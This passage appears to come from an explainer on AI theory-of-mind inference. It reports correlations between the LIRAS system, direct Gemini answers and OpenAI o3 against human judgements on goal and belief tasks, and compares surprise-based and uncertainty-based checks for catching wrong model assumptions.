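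The table gives the correlations Ying and colleagues found between the system's answers and people's average judgements in the food-truck task, a task about an astronaut crossing different terrains, and versions of Doors, Keys & Gems with altered rules.

| Task | LIRAS | Same written model, but Gemini answers directly | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
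| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Keys: each works once | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Keys: each door needs two | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Keys: reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Keys: open a different colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Keys: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Gemini could not do the inference reliably even when given the model, as the middle column of results shows, so writing a good model is not enough. In the key puzzles, LIRAS's judgments matched people's about as closely as the judgments of two random halves of the participants matched each other (0.73 to 0.80).

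One pair of trials shows how the written rules affect the inference. A player walks up a few steps and turns right, towards a blue key and gem B. If each key works only once, people and LIRAS rate gem B as the more likely goal. If keys are reusable, the blue key could also open both doors on the way to gem A, and people and LIRAS rate the two gems about equally likely. The other systems still favour gem B when keys are reusable.

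LIRAS has no rule for enlarging its model. It generates a new program only if the current one fails to run, and it bases its answer on the first one that works. Ying and colleagues saw little difference in meaning between the programs that ran, but their instructions stated the rules and listed every available action, which left less to interpretation than everyday situations do.

A program can run without errors and still contain a wrong assumption. For example, Gemini has to state whether the person can see the whole map, and if it wrongly answers yes, the program leaves out beliefs and computes precise probabilities as if the person were never mistaken. The inference program's weights add up to Z, the probability of the observed actions under the model, so the system could write several models and give more weight to those with a higher Z. Each added model would require more planning,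 and all the models would have to describe the same actions in the same way.

Ying and colleagues tried to include AutoToM in their comparison, but the language models could not describe the animations accurately enough. In one case, GPT-4o described a player collecting two keys when the player had only taken a few steps.

### What surprise and uncertainty can reveal

The switching model rechecks its assumptions when behaviour is surprising, and AutoToM does so when its answer is uncertain. The coffee example shows that these checks catch different mistakes. In each row of the table, an observer uses a small model that leaves something out. In the second row, the colleague thinks the coffee is in the kitchen and the tea is in the lounge, and the larger model lets her change her mind with probability 0.1 between steps.

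| Small model's assumption | What she does | Small model's answer | Surprise (nats) | Surprise if she had acted as expected | Larger model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the coffee is in the lounge | Walks to the kitchen | Coffee, 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.11 | Coffee, 0.83 |
| She never changes her mind | Takes five steps towards the kitchen, then two towards the lounge | Coffee, 0.999 | 5.82 | 1.43 | Tea, 0.91 |
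| She believes the coffee is in the kitchen | Walks to the lounge | Tea, 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tea, 0.64 |

When she walks to the kitchen even though the observer assumes she knows the coffee is in the lounge, both checks work, because the small model's answer is an even split and the walk is surprising. When she turns round after five steps, only the surprise check works. The small model assigns a probability close to 1 to her wanting coffee, so AutoToM's rule would accept an answer that is probably wrong.

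Neither check helps when the observer wrongly assumes that she believes the coffee is in the kitchen. Her walk to the lounge looks like an ordinary trip for tea, so it is unsurprising, and the observer confidently infers that she wants tea. If AutoToM tried adding the missing belief variable, it would reject it, because allowing for other beliefs lowers the probability of tea to 0.64, which reduces the score. To notice the problem, the observer would have to run the larger model anyway, or already know that people are often mistaken about where the coffee is.
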